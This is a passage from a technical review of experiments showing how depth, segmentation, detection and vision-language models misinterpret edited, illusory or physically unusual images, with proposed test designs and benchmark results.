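A more basic difficulty is that the altered images have possible physical explanations, since black cables or strips of tape hanging in front of the camera could produce much the same picture. If a depth model outputs thin objects close to the camera, it is wrong about the original room, but its output is physically possible. The cage that Nugent and colleagues put around their chairs was a real object in the 3D scene, so a correct depth map had to include it, and a model that suppressed every unexpected dark line would fail that test.

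Zhang and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, treat strange edges as local oddities and keep a stable impression of the room. This is plausible, since a person would probably take the lines for scribbles on the photograph. But the study included no human participants, so it doesn't show how much people's depth estimates would change when dark lines cover 36% of a picture.

The experiment is good evidence that false edges can strongly affect depth models, and that resistance to noise doesn't guarantee resistance to false edges. It is much weaker evidence that the models lack physical checks. A model with no such checks would behave as these did, but so might one that checked and settled on cables. In places, Zhang and colleagues are careful about this, writing that they found no behavioural evidence of physical verification without claiming that the networks are incapable of it.

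A better test would use two sets of lines with the same darkness, width and coverage. One set would come from cables in a rendered 3D scene, with correct shadows and occlusion. The other would have physically impossible shadows or occlusion, such as a single line that passes in front of a table and behind the wall at the back of the room. A model with physical checks should include the cables in its depth map and leave out the impossible lines. Treating both sets alike would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks these checks.

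The harbour photograph has the opposite problem: a real edge that may be faint. Repainting the grey ship red in a rendered harbour scene would be a simple way to test how much depth models depend on visible edges, since the colour doesn't change the true depth.

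## Controlled experiments on segmentation and object recognition

The centaur is mainly a grouping error, so tests of depth models are only indirect evidence about it. Experiments on object recognition are more direct. Some test whether a network's labels depend on how an object's parts fit together, and others test how one object affects the labels of its neighbours.

### How a torso could end up on a horse

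In this example, the pony and camera are the same as in the contact-point example, and the pony is 10 m from the camera. A person 1.75 m tall stands 1 m behind the pony's shoulder, and the edge of the photograph cuts off the pony's head and neck. The pony's body hides the person up to a height of 1.12 m. The person's visible chest, shoulders and head rise 57 pixels above the line of the pony's back. An object at the pony's distance would have to be 57 cm tall to span 57 pixels, which is roughly how far a pony of this size might raise its head above its back.

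A segmentation network computes features for small patches of the image. Patches on the flank and legs show a horse's coat and joints, while patches above the back show a jacket, shoulders and a face. The network can label all of these patches correctly without determining how many creatures there are.

The network also has to find the boundary between the person and the pony. When one object partly hides another, the nearer object's outline continues unbroken and the farther object's outline stops against it, forming a T. Because the pony is in front, the line of its back should run unbroken below the person, with both sides of the jacket ending at it. On a centaur, the sides of the torso would curve into the back. But if the jacket and the pony's coat are the same brown, the line of the back may be too faint to detect where they meet, and the sides of the jacket then seem to run straight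 into the pony's outline.

Even a clear line may not help if the network gives it no special importance. According to *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), networks that classify photographs probably do so without separating objects from their backgrounds. An object's outline would then matter no more than a stripe or a fold in its surface. Segmentation networks learn from labelled outlines, so they should be less affected.

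The last step is grouping. In most side views of a horse, the shape rising from the shoulders is its neck. A network that has learned this pattern and finds no clear boundary may assign the pixels of the person's torso to the horse. Training images of riders make this error less likely, because their labels separate a person above a horse's back from the horse. If a network learned mostly from such images, it might separate the two, but its output could still imply that the person was riding.

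Other evidence in the photograph could separate the person from the pony, though each kind is easy to lose.

| Evidence | In this photograph | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Depth discontinuity | A jump from 10 m to 11 m, or 10%, along the back | The person leans on the pony. A gap of 30 cm is a jump of only 3%, about the average error of the best depth models |
| Human legs | If the belly is 65 cm above the ground, 47 pixels of shin and boot show beneath it. The boots end 18 pixels higher in the image than the hooves | Long grass or the pony's own legs cover them |
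| Shadows | A second shadow on the ground starts at the person's boots | The sky is overcast, or the pony hides that patch of ground |

A person looking at the photograph probably finds the legs the most convincing evidence. To use this evidence, a network has to connect the boots below the pony's belly with the torso above its back, although the pony's body separates the two in the image.

### Parts in the wrong places

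A network that identified objects only from local features would not detect anything wrong with a centaur, because each part looks normal. The 2018 paper tested whether networks rely on local features in this way, using displays that kept those features but disrupted the overall shape. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as they did for ordinary shapes.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, followed this up with animal silhouettes, comparing whole ones with fragmented ones and with "Frankensteins". To make a Frankenstein, they cut a silhouette along its horizontal midline, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. A horse altered this way keeps its head and hooves, but its head is above its hind legs.

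Frankensteins confused people but not convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision before transformers. Baker and Elder also tried changes to training and structure that were meant to make the networks more like the brain, but none made them sensitive to the arrangement of parts. No network accurately predicted people's answers from trial to trial. In a York University statement, Elder connects the result to traffic safety systems, which have to correctly group the visible fragments of vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians that partly hide one another.

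In one sense the networks did well, since a Frankenstein horse is made entirely of horse parts and "horse" is a reasonable label. The result matters for the centaur because the label alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with the body. The result is weaker evidence about grouping, which the experiment didn't measure.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out two limitations of the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and black-and-white silhouettes can hide small differences in arrangement.

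Transformers can in principle relate distant parts of an image directly, so they might be expected to do better. The early results weren't encouraging. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) cites previous work in which vision transformers also relied more on texture than on shape and failed to capture the arrangement of parts. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, measured 92 models, including seven vision transformers, with an index based on each network's internal features:

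index = tolerance to moving, rotating and resizing − tolerance to scrambling

Tolerance is how similar a network's features stay after an image is changed. A network that represents shape well should respond similarly to a church when its image is rotated, but very differently when the image is cut into squares and shuffled, which would give an index near 1. The trained models had low to modest scores. Training the network ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures raised its preference for shape over texture from 0.214 to 0.814, but raised its index only from 0.242 to 0.250. A network can therefore base its decisions on shape and still represent the arrangement of parts poorly.

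The 2025 test is more favourable to some models. Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because the pieces are identical, a network that only collected local features would have no basis for labelling the two pictures differently. A model scores a point only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

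The team tested 86 models. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.61%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, scored 77.78%, although the two were about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (76.35% and 74.96%). One version of DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, scored 61.11%. The best models scored almost as well as people. So the type of network matters less than how it is trained, and Baker and Elder's result no longer describes vision models in general. *When Models See Wholes* (2026) reports the same division among 86 models. Networks trained on labelled categories failed, while those trained without labels or with language were highly sensitive to arrangement.

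Doshi and colleagues then restricted DINOv2's attention, the mechanism by which each patch draws information from other patches. The score dropped sharply when patches in the middle layers could use only neighbours one or two patches away, but hardly changed when they could use only more distant patches. Connecting the boots with the torso in the pony photograph is also a long-range comparison.

Depth Anything V2 builds on DINOv2, so some current systems start from features that do reflect the arrangement of parts. But each picture in the anagram test shows a normal animal or object, so the test measures whether a model can recognise a familiar arrangement, not whether it can reject an unfamiliar one. A model could score 100% on wolves and elephants and still label the pony with a human chest as a horse, because a horse is the closest familiar arrangement.

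### Added objects that change other labels

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in a picture of a living room. The detector, one of the best at the time, missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in another. Adding the elephant also changed the results for objects it didn't touch. The detector no longer found a cup and a book in some versions, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

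To measure how common such effects were, the team moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. At each position they matched the new boxes with the original ones and calculated

score = sum of the overlaps between matched boxes / the larger of (new boxes − 1) and original boxes

The subtraction accounts for the pasted object. If a room has five detected objects and one disappears while the others stay unchanged, the score is 4 / 5 = 0.8.

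| Share of positions with a score | All positions | Pasted object covers none of the original detections |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20.6% | 4.5% |
| Below 0.95 | 53.7% | 9.0% |
| Below 0.99 | 75.6% | 22.4% |

The right-hand column is more interesting, since an object that covers a cup will obviously affect the cup's detection. The 22.4% includes tiny shifts in box position that hardly matter. Losing one object out of five counts at the 0.95 threshold but not at 0.5, so the 4.5% counts only much larger changes. Effects at a distance occurred at a minority of positions.

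Rosenfeld and colleagues looked more closely at one mistake, in which a different detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label, but also blanking the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat corrected it to "cat". When the team then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". So the label depended on pixels that weren't part of the cat, both inside and outside the box. The same could happen to the person behind the pony, since a box around the torso is likely to include some of the pony's back.

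Another possible cause is the step that removes duplicate boxes. A detector often proposes several overlapping boxes and keeps the one with the highest score. If a pasted object lowers that score, a previously discarded box can replace the original, and this may affect other boxes in turn. A label change far from the pasted object therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned that elephants don't belong in living rooms.

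In a better-known demonstration, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) placed a guitar over a picture of a monkey in the jungle in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*. The network then labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird. It also labelled the monkey a person when a motorbike or a bicycle was added, and it labelled the bicycle's handlebar a bird. Yuille and Liu suggest that the network had learned that people carry guitars more often than monkeys do, and that an object near a monkey in the jungle is more likely to be a bird than a guitar.

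Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the animal's face and fur favour "monkey" over "person" by 20 to 1, but the training images show people with guitars 1,000 times as often as monkeys with guitars. Multiplying the odds gives 50 to 1 in favour of a person. But the guitar also covered part of the monkey, so the network had less evidence of fur. Wang and colleagues give no error rates for these pictures, which illustrate what can happen but don't establish how often it does or how much of the effect comes from context.

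All these networks are from 2018 or earlier, so SAM 3 may not make the same mistakes. The underlying problem is still relevant, because context is useful in most photographs but misleading in a few. Context probably helps with the person behind the pony, since people often appear with horses and the two are labelled separately in training data. It is less useful in the harbour, because ships and boats both belong there.

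### Five legs counted as four

A system that relies heavily on what is usual can also make the opposite mistake and report an ordinary scene when the image shows a strange one. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by using an image generator to produce side views of well-known animals and then add an extra leg to each. After checking the images by hand, they kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They saved each image at three sizes and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

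The five vision-language models in the main test were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered animals was 2.12%. GPT-4.1 did best, at 9.52%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 3.7 got none right.

The study also covered altered logos, flags, chess sets, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Across all seven categories, the models were right 17.05% of the time, and 75.70% of their answers were the correct value for the unaltered version. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

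Poor counting can't explain all of this, because the models counted correctly when the number was the expected one. The picture's background seemed to contribute to the bias. When Vo and colleagues removed it, average accuracy over the seven subjects rose to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell to 35.12%. Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image helped very little, and so did showing them examples of altered animals first.

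A simple probe trained on features from a vision-language model's image encoder reached 95.26% accuracy on the leg-counting task. Outside researchers can't inspect the five main models, so this figure presumably comes from other models with public weights. The probe's accuracy suggests that the features represent the extra leg but that this information has too little influence on the model's answer. Zou and Marttinen found a similar gap between features and answers for depth order.

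The main models tested are from 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Vo and colleagues observed similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later that year, and *CounterCount* (2026) studies the same bias in counting. This is a reason to test newer models for the bias, though their error rates may be quite different.

For the centaur photograph, this bias would usually be an advantage. A model that always described horses and people as ordinary horses and people would avoid the impossible interpretation, but it wouldn't have worked out where the person was standing, and it might add a saddle that isn't there. Given a picture of a bronze centaur in a park, the same model might report a rider on a horse. Correct answers about natural photographs therefore can't show whether a model has used the evidence in the image or replaced it with the most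 common scene, so a test also needs pictures in which the unusual interpretation is correct.

### Unfamiliar objects and overlapping bodies

None of these experiments measures how often a segmentation model joins a person to an animal. Most score labels or counts, and a model can get both right while drawing the wrong outlines. For example, a network might label the pony photograph "person and horse" but include the person's chest in the horse's outline.

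Unfamiliar objects raise a similar difficulty, because outlining an object and naming it are separate tasks. A system can outline a bronze centaur perfectly but have no suitable name for it, or know the word but draw one mask around the bronze person and another around the bronze horse. Vo and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence that a system can still outline an object with an odd shape. They removed the backgrounds from their altered animals and logos with LangSAM, a tool that segments whatever a text prompt names, and cutting off the extra legs would have defeated the purpose. However, the published average doesn't separate the animals from the other subjects, and the team didn't score the masks.

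A direct test could use rendered versions of the pony scene that vary four factors: whether the person stands 0.3, 1 or 3 m behind the pony, whether the pony's head is in the frame, whether the person's jacket is brown or red, and whether grass covers the person's legs. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, or 1,200 images if each is rendered with 50 different person-pony pairs. The outcome measure would be the share of images in which one mask covers most of both bodies.

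The pattern of errors would help identify the cause. If merging was common only with a brown jacket, the weak boundary would be the main problem. If it was common only with the pony's head out of the frame, the network would seem to be substituting the torso for the neck. The test should also include real riders and bronze centaurs, because a model that separated every human shape from every horse shape would make no mistakes on the 1,200 images but would wrongly split each statue into two objects.

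### What edited pictures can show about natural ones

Editing an image lets researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same, which helps them find causes. If a system relabels a chair as a couch when an elephant is added across the room, something about the elephant caused the change. But an edit usually introduces more than researchers intend. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that cutting and pasting leaves abrupt edges unlike those in the training photographs. A pasted elephant also has the wrong lighting and casts no shadow.

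The team partly addressed the strangeness of the combinations by copying objects to new places within the same photograph. Mistakes still occurred, including a cow's foot near a television that was labelled as a remote control. Mixing photographs therefore isn't necessary for the effect, but the copied objects also had pasted edges. A useful control would be to paste an ordinary chair into the living room with the same kind of edge. If the chair disturbed other labels as often as the elephant did, the editing would explain the errors better than the presence of an unusual object.

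Pasted edges could bias a test of grouping in the other direction, because the sharp border and mismatched light around a pasted person would help a network separate that person from a horse. In a natural photograph, the same lens and light affect both bodies, so the boundary between them may be weaker. A segmenter that passed a test with pasted people could then do worse on natural photographs.

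Generated pictures avoid the hard edges but have their own peculiarities. The anagrams look like paintings of single objects on a grey background, so no object hides another. In the study of altered animals, the generator that added the legs could have left other traces. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures suggest that the questions and subjects weren't the problem, but some of the added legs may still have looked unnatural. Even so, a badly drawn extra leg should still be counted, and the models mostly gave the usual number.

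Tests on edited pictures also can't measure how often an error happens in ordinary use, because researchers choose difficult arrangements. Suppose a segmenter merged the two bodies in 20% of test images like the pony scene, and such arrangements appear in 1 photograph in 100,000. The error would then affect 1 photograph in 500,000, which would probably be acceptable in photo editing. But a camera recording 30 frames a second produces 500,000 frames in less than five hours, so how much the error matters depends heavily on where the system is used and what it does with the result.

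## Tests on pictures, mirrors and rendered violations of physics

A mural on the end wall of an alley can make the alley seem to continue. A depth model that places the painted street 30 m behind the wall is wrong, but its depth map describes an alley that could exist, so knowledge of physics alone wouldn't expose the error. By contrast, a rendered image of a teapot hanging in the air above a table shows a scene that does break a physical rule, and a system should report the violation.

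The harbour photograph differs from these tests because the scene is ordinary but the false interpretation, a ship on a truck, is physically impossible. A system could interpret every mural correctly and still have no way to reject that interpretation. It could also detect every floating teapot and still accept the ship on the truck, because the photographed scene itself obeys physics.

### Painted walls and printed pictures

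For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues collected images of five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls or floors, printed or drawn pictures, video replayed on screens, holograms, and mirrors or other reflective surfaces. Their training set has about 179,000 frames, nearly all from web videos. Depth Anything V2 produced the first depth labels, but these were completely wrong inside the illusions. People therefore marked each illusion and a neighbouring area of the same surface, using their own knowledge that, for example, a mural is as flat as its wall. A program then fitted a plane to the neighbouring area and extended it across the illusion.

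The test set has 617 real frames from 72 scenes and covers only paintings, pictures and replayed video. To measure the true depth, the team fixed a stereo camera and a laser depth camera together and used a checkerboard to work out their relative positions. A program transferred the laser distances to the stereo camera's left image, keeping the nearest point where several landed on one pixel. It then projected the result back to the laser camera and discarded points that didn't match.

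The main error measure is disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the two images of a stereo pair:

disparity = distance between the cameras × focal length / distance to the point

For cameras 6 cm apart with a focal length of 700 pixels, a wall 1.5 m away has a disparity of 0.06 × 700 / 1.5 = 28 pixels. If a model underestimates the disparity by 5 pixels, it places the wall at 1.83 m.

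| Method | Input | Average disparity error, in pixels | Pixels off by more than 5 | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | One image | 21.2 | 53.2% | 63.7% |
| Depth Pro | One image | 12.3 | 62.4% | 65.9% |
| Depth Pro, rescaled | One image | 4.4 | 24.7% | 93.8% |
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 5.8 | 30.6% | 92.9% |
| VGGT | Several views | 6.2 | 37.2% | 78.5% |
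| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 1.6 | 3.0% | 99.2% |
| Selective-RAFT | Stereo pair | 1.6 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| Yao and colleagues' fusion method | Stereo pair | 1.8 | 3.6% | 99.6% |

Single-image models did much worse than stereo methods, partly for reasons unrelated to illusions. Fitting one scale and shift to Depth Pro's output, using the true depth, removed almost two thirds of its average error. That part was an error in overall distance, which the model could also have made on a blank wall. The remaining errors were still several times those of stereo methods.

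The last column shows how a common benchmark measure can hide this kind of failure. An estimate of 1.83 m for a wall at 1.5 m counts as correct because it is within a factor of 1.25. However, a false hollow 33 cm deep would matter to a robot reaching for the wall.

A good painting sends almost the same light to a single camera as the scene it depicts. Converging lines and shading usually indicate depth, so a model trained on ordinary photographs will tend to predict depth in the painting too. Stereo matching, which compares images from two viewpoints, avoids this mistake. A doorway painted on a brick wall shifts between the two images by as much as the bricks around it, so stereo matching places it at the same distance as the wall.

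However, a second view helps only if the model uses it. VGGT combines several views with knowledge learned from single images, but its errors were close to those of Depth Anything V2. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues.

### Why glass and mirrors defeat stereo

Stereo matching assumes that a feature visible in both images belongs to one point on a surface, but in a mirror the feature belongs to a reflection. If a mirror is 2 m away and a lamp stands 3 m in front of it, the lamp's reflection appears 3 m behind the glass, and stereo matching will place it about 5 m from the camera. That distance is correct for the reflection, but a robot that relied on it would drive into the mirror. With a clean window, stereo matching measures the distance to whatever is on the other side instead of the distance to the glass.

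A single-image model has a better chance here, because a frame, a bathroom sink or a faint highlight may indicate that a surface is present. But Yao and colleagues avoided single-image depth estimates when they prepared their mirror data, because a model might give the depth of either the mirror or the reflected room.

They tested reflective and transparent materials on Booster, an existing stereo dataset. RAFT-Stereo was off by more than 2 pixels on 13.1% of non-transparent pixels and 67.8% of transparent ones. Depth Anything V2 exceeded that limit more often, on 47.3% and 78.0%, but its average error on transparent surfaces was 7.2 pixels, compared with 9.6 for RAFT-Stereo. RAFT-Stereo was therefore far more precise on non-transparent materials, but its failures on transparent ones tended to be larger.

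### Choosing which depth to trust

Since the two sources have different weaknesses, Yao and colleagues built a system that combines them. One branch calculates disparity from a stereo pair, and the other runs Depth Anything V2 on the left image. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, then receives the left image and both depth results and is prompted to say whether the scene contains transparent or reflective objects such as mirrors, windows or showcases.

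The language model's internal features guide an image generator, which helps produce a confidence map of where stereo is reliable. The system learns to produce this map from training images where stereo errors can be found by comparison with the true depth. It uses the reliable areas to convert Depth Anything V2's relative depth to the stereo scale, and a final network merges the two sources.

On transparent surfaces, the fusion method had errors of more than 2 pixels at 56.8% of pixels, compared with 66.6% for the best stereo method. Over whole Booster images, the figures were 13.8% and 16.8%. Most of the improvement on transparent surfaces seems to depend on the language model, because a version that merged the same two sources without it had errors that large at 68.5% of pixels. On the real frames of paintings, pictures and screens, the fusion method did no better than the best stereo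 methods, because stereo was already reliable there.

The language model contributes common sense only about materials, which is what its prompt covers, and no step checks whether the resulting scene could exist. In the harbour, it would presumably find no glass, and the system would rely on stereo. With cameras 6 cm apart and the harbour's focal length of 1,000 pixels, the truck has a disparity of 0.6 pixels and the ship 0.03. The difference is smaller than the average error of every method in the table. With cameras 50 cm apart, the disparities would be 5 and 0.25 pixels, probably enough to separate the ship from the truck.

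### The same street art with less around it

Cropping a picture removes information about the surroundings without changing the surface shown. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, used cropping to test single-image models on 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements. They outlined each flat or gently curved surface that carries an illusion, excluded any real people or objects on it, and made four crops of each photograph. In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted a flat road from the whole street scene but predicted large obstacles from a crop of the same road.

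The main score measures bends in the depth map inside the outlined area. For three neighbouring depths, a bend is

first depth − 2 × middle depth + last depth

which is 0 for an even slope such as 5, 6, 7 and 2 for a ridge such as 6, 5, 6, where the middle point is nearest to the camera. The score combines the strongest bends from the full photographs and the crops, so a higher number means more false relief. Depth Pro scored 649, the large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995 and Marigold scored 1,427. The first Depth Anything scored only 495, so the newer version did worse here.

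These numbers don't measure the false relief in metres, because the researchers first stretch the depths in each area to a common range. Nguyen and colleagues also edited the illusion out of an image while keeping the surroundings. The score was 861 with the illusion and about 54 without it, so the painted pattern must account for most of the bending.

They then trained a small add-on for Depth Anything V2, with about 4 million parameters, on 421 of the photographs. The training penalised bends inside the outlined areas and kept the output close to the original model's elsewhere. The score fell by 94%, to 59. On Yao and colleagues' real frames, the average disparity error fell from 5.8 to 1.75 pixels, matching the fusion method's error with only one image. But large errors were more common than with the fusion method, with 6.6% of pixels off by more than 5 pixels, against 3.6%.

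This is good evidence that targeted training can correct a specific error even when a single image leaves the depth ambiguous. Accuracy on ordinary photographs seems to drop only slightly. The adapted model correctly identified the nearer of two points in 96.1% of cases, compared with 97.1% for a version trained without the penalty on bends. However, a model that has learned to flatten patterns on roads might also flatten a real pothole or speed bump, and Nguyen and colleagues haven't yet tested this.

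### Real scenes that look impossible

Photographs of chance alignments are closer to the centaur and the ship. For *BLINK-Twice*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 345 misleading photographs from the internet. In one, a man stands in front of a tree whose leaves look like an enormous hairstyle. In another, refraction in water makes a man's head appear separate from his body. Others show a dog whose head covers a man's face, or a golf ball that looks gigantic in a distant man's hand because it is close to the lens.

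The tests use yes-or-no questions, usually two for each photograph, one with the answer "no" and one with "yes". For 103 of the images, the team also used GPT-4o to make an edited version in which the false impression is true. For example, if hands only seem to be holding a hamburger in the photograph, they hold a real one in the edited version. A model that always rejected the strange interpretation would fail on the edited pictures.

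| Model | Both questions about an image correct | All four questions about an original and its edited version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| o1 | 39.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 6.25% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than guessing partly because it rarely answered "yes". It was right on 68.0% of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 13.4% of those whose answer was "yes". If the test had included only the "no" questions, the model would have looked quite good at resisting illusions, with a score close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 72.9%.

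These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The test design is still valuable because few others use natural photographs in which the true scene is physically possible but the tempting interpretation sometimes isn't. The questions only test answers in words, so a model could answer correctly that the man's head is attached to his body even if a depth model or segmenter separated the two.

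Ye and colleagues found that models usually did better when they reasoned step by step or examined the image again over several turns. This fits the idea that a wrong first impression of an unusual photograph can be corrected, as it often is for people.

### Rendered violations

In real photographs the physics is always right, so a test of whether models notice broken physics needs artificial images. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, used a rendering program to create 500 families of simple indoor scenes. Each family has one correct image and ten with a violation, which makes 5,500 images. The violations are:

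- a floating object
- impossible occlusion, where a farther object covers a nearer one
- a missing cast shadow
- a missing shadow at the point of contact
- a shadow in the wrong direction
- a shadow that doesn't fit the light on the object
- a missing reflection
- a reflection at the wrong angle
- a reflection of the wrong object
- a highlight in the wrong place

A model must decide whether the image is consistent, name the violation, draw a box around the affected area and explain the problem. The researchers trained small add-ons for each of three vision-language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 300 of the families, and then tested the models.

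The main score is macro-F1. For one label, precision is the share of images given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of images deserving the label that get it. These combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 50 test images show floating objects and a model labels 60 images "floating", 40 of them correctly, its precision for that label is 67%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 score is 73%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all 11 labels, including "correct image". Accuracy at detecting violations would be misleading, because a model that always answered "violation" would be right for 10 of every 11 images.

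Before the extra training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1.2% and labelled nearly every correct image as a violation. The table shows its results afterwards.

| Test | Naming the violation (macro-F1) | Deciding whether there is one (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: new scenes of the same kind | 64.0% | 94.8% |
| New shapes, materials and lighting | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Violations constructed in a new way | 40.8% | 77.9% |
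| People, on standard scenes | 82.0% | 96.0% |

On standard scenes, the adapted model was nearly as good as people at deciding whether anything was wrong. The other two models scored 66.0% and 67.8% at naming the violation, slightly higher than LLaVA.

The third test is the most informative because it separates a physical rule from the traces left by the method used to break it. For example, the program can make a shadow point in the wrong direction by moving the light that casts it or by copying a shadow from another rendering of the scene. Copying may leave a faint border or a slight change of colour. A model that learned to detect the border would do well on copied shadows, even in scenes with unfamiliar objects and lighting, but badly when the program moved the light instead.

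In this test, the training images used only one method to construct each violation and the test images used another, while the general appearance stayed the same. A model that had learned how shadows relate to lights should have lost few points. LLaVA lost 23.2, about twice as many as with the new shapes and lighting, so much of its success on standard scenes must have depended on how the researchers made the violations.

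It probably also learned something more general, since 40.8% is far above the roughly 9% expected from guessing among 11 labels. The researchers tried to match the size and strength of the violations between methods, but some new versions may have been harder to notice. The published human scores cover only the standard scenes, so they don't show how much harder the new versions were for people.

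Impossible occlusion is the violation most closely related to depth order. In an earlier pilot test, LLaVA found 99.3% of floating objects but didn't correctly label a single case of impossible occlusion, calling them "floating" instead. That answer may be more reasonable than the score suggests. When a box standing behind a ball is shown covering it, the box's base appears higher in the image than the ball's. The same picture could show a box floating in front of the ball, which would violate support but not occlusion. A single picture may not determine which rule is broken, so wrong labels in this category are weak evidence that a model doesn't understand occlusion.

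These results are weak evidence about the strongest systems, because LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and all three models are much smaller than leading commercial ones. The results are more useful as a warning about test design, since any model trained on artificial violations could learn the same shortcuts.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models have also had trouble with images that contradict normal expectations, at least in tests from early 2026. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and visual anomalies for *Seeing Is Believing?*. The anomalies include structural impossibilities and rare but possible things, such as a hand with six fingers. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3% for people. On anomalies, it scored about 44%, compared with 87% for people and 28% for guessing.

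The version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT got at most 2.3% of the anomaly questions right. Random guessing would have scored much higher, so the model must have consistently chosen particular wrong answers. These were probably the stereotyped answers, such as five fingers, that Hou and colleagues deliberately included among the options. GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.9% on the same questions without receiving the images. Vo and colleagues found the same kind of bias with five-legged animals.

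GPT-4 Turbo also answered 88% of the questions about motion illusions correctly without the images, presumably because it assumed that a still image doesn't move. A model can therefore score well on familiar illusions by knowing about illusions, without seeing the images. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step barely changed its overall score, from 55.0% to 54.9%. Hou and colleagues found that most errors began with a misperception, which the reasoning then justified.

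*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) reports low scores on another error-detection test. Across the main subsets of the data, GPT-5 scored between 26% and 37%, and GPT-4o scored between 14% and 24%.

In a related test, *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) used only physically possible scenes and more recent models. It asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash about rendered scenes of coloured cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. Each question concerns one of five relations: whether one object is closer, taller, touching another, between two others, or narrow enough to fit through a gap. The flat picture suggests the right answer to half of the questions and the wrong answer to the rest.

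In one scene, a pink cube 1.12 scene units wide would fit in the 1.85-unit gap between two other objects. The cube is nearer to the camera, so it looks wider than the gap in the image, spanning 132 pixels to the gap's 60. All three models said the cube wouldn't fit.

Dan measured how far the answers followed the picture with a simple difference:

gap = accuracy when the picture is right − accuracy when the picture is misleading

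On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was correct on 96.0% of the first kind and 61.0% of the second, a gap of 35 percentage points. Across the three models and three levels of difficulty, the gaps ranged from 18 to 37 percentage points.

The touching questions are the most relevant to the harbour, because their misleading cue is that two outlines meet in the picture. But all the misleading examples of touching also involve occlusion, so it isn't clear which of the two causes the errors. Leaving out touching and "between", which has a similar problem, reduces the gaps to 7–29 points.

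When Dan gave the models the objects' positions on the ground and exact definitions of the relations, they answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. They could reason about the scene once they had its layout, but had difficulty getting the layout from the picture. Such a model might be able to work out that a truck can't carry a 200 m ship, and still misinterpret a picture because it gets the ship's position wrong.

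Dan also asked the models to draw each scene from above. The drawings mostly put the objects in the right depth order but too close together in depth. GPT-5.5 nearly copied the flat picture, while Opus 5.5 corrected about 60% of the distortion, roughly as much as people do when judging real scenes.

These results come from the models' low reasoning setting. On the questions about fitting through a gap, a higher setting reduced the difference for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 but didn't remove it. The problem also appeared in ordinary photographs, where the three models lost 10 to 22 points when the lower of two objects was farther away. The rendered shapes had random sizes, so the models couldn't use familiar size as they could with a ship. Their errors on cubes and cones may therefore overstate how often they would misjudge the harbour.

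## Misread vehicles and people in deployed driving systems

Official records cover some cases where driving systems misinterpreted real roads, in situations that no researcher had designed. In the United States, a company that recalls its software must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The report describes the defect and the events that led to the recall.

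Besides working out depth, grouping and labels, a driving system has to predict where each object will go and plan its own path accordingly. In the best-documented crashes, the main problem usually seems to have been a wrong label, a wrong prediction or a bad response to something the system had detected, rather than an error in distance.

### People hidden from view

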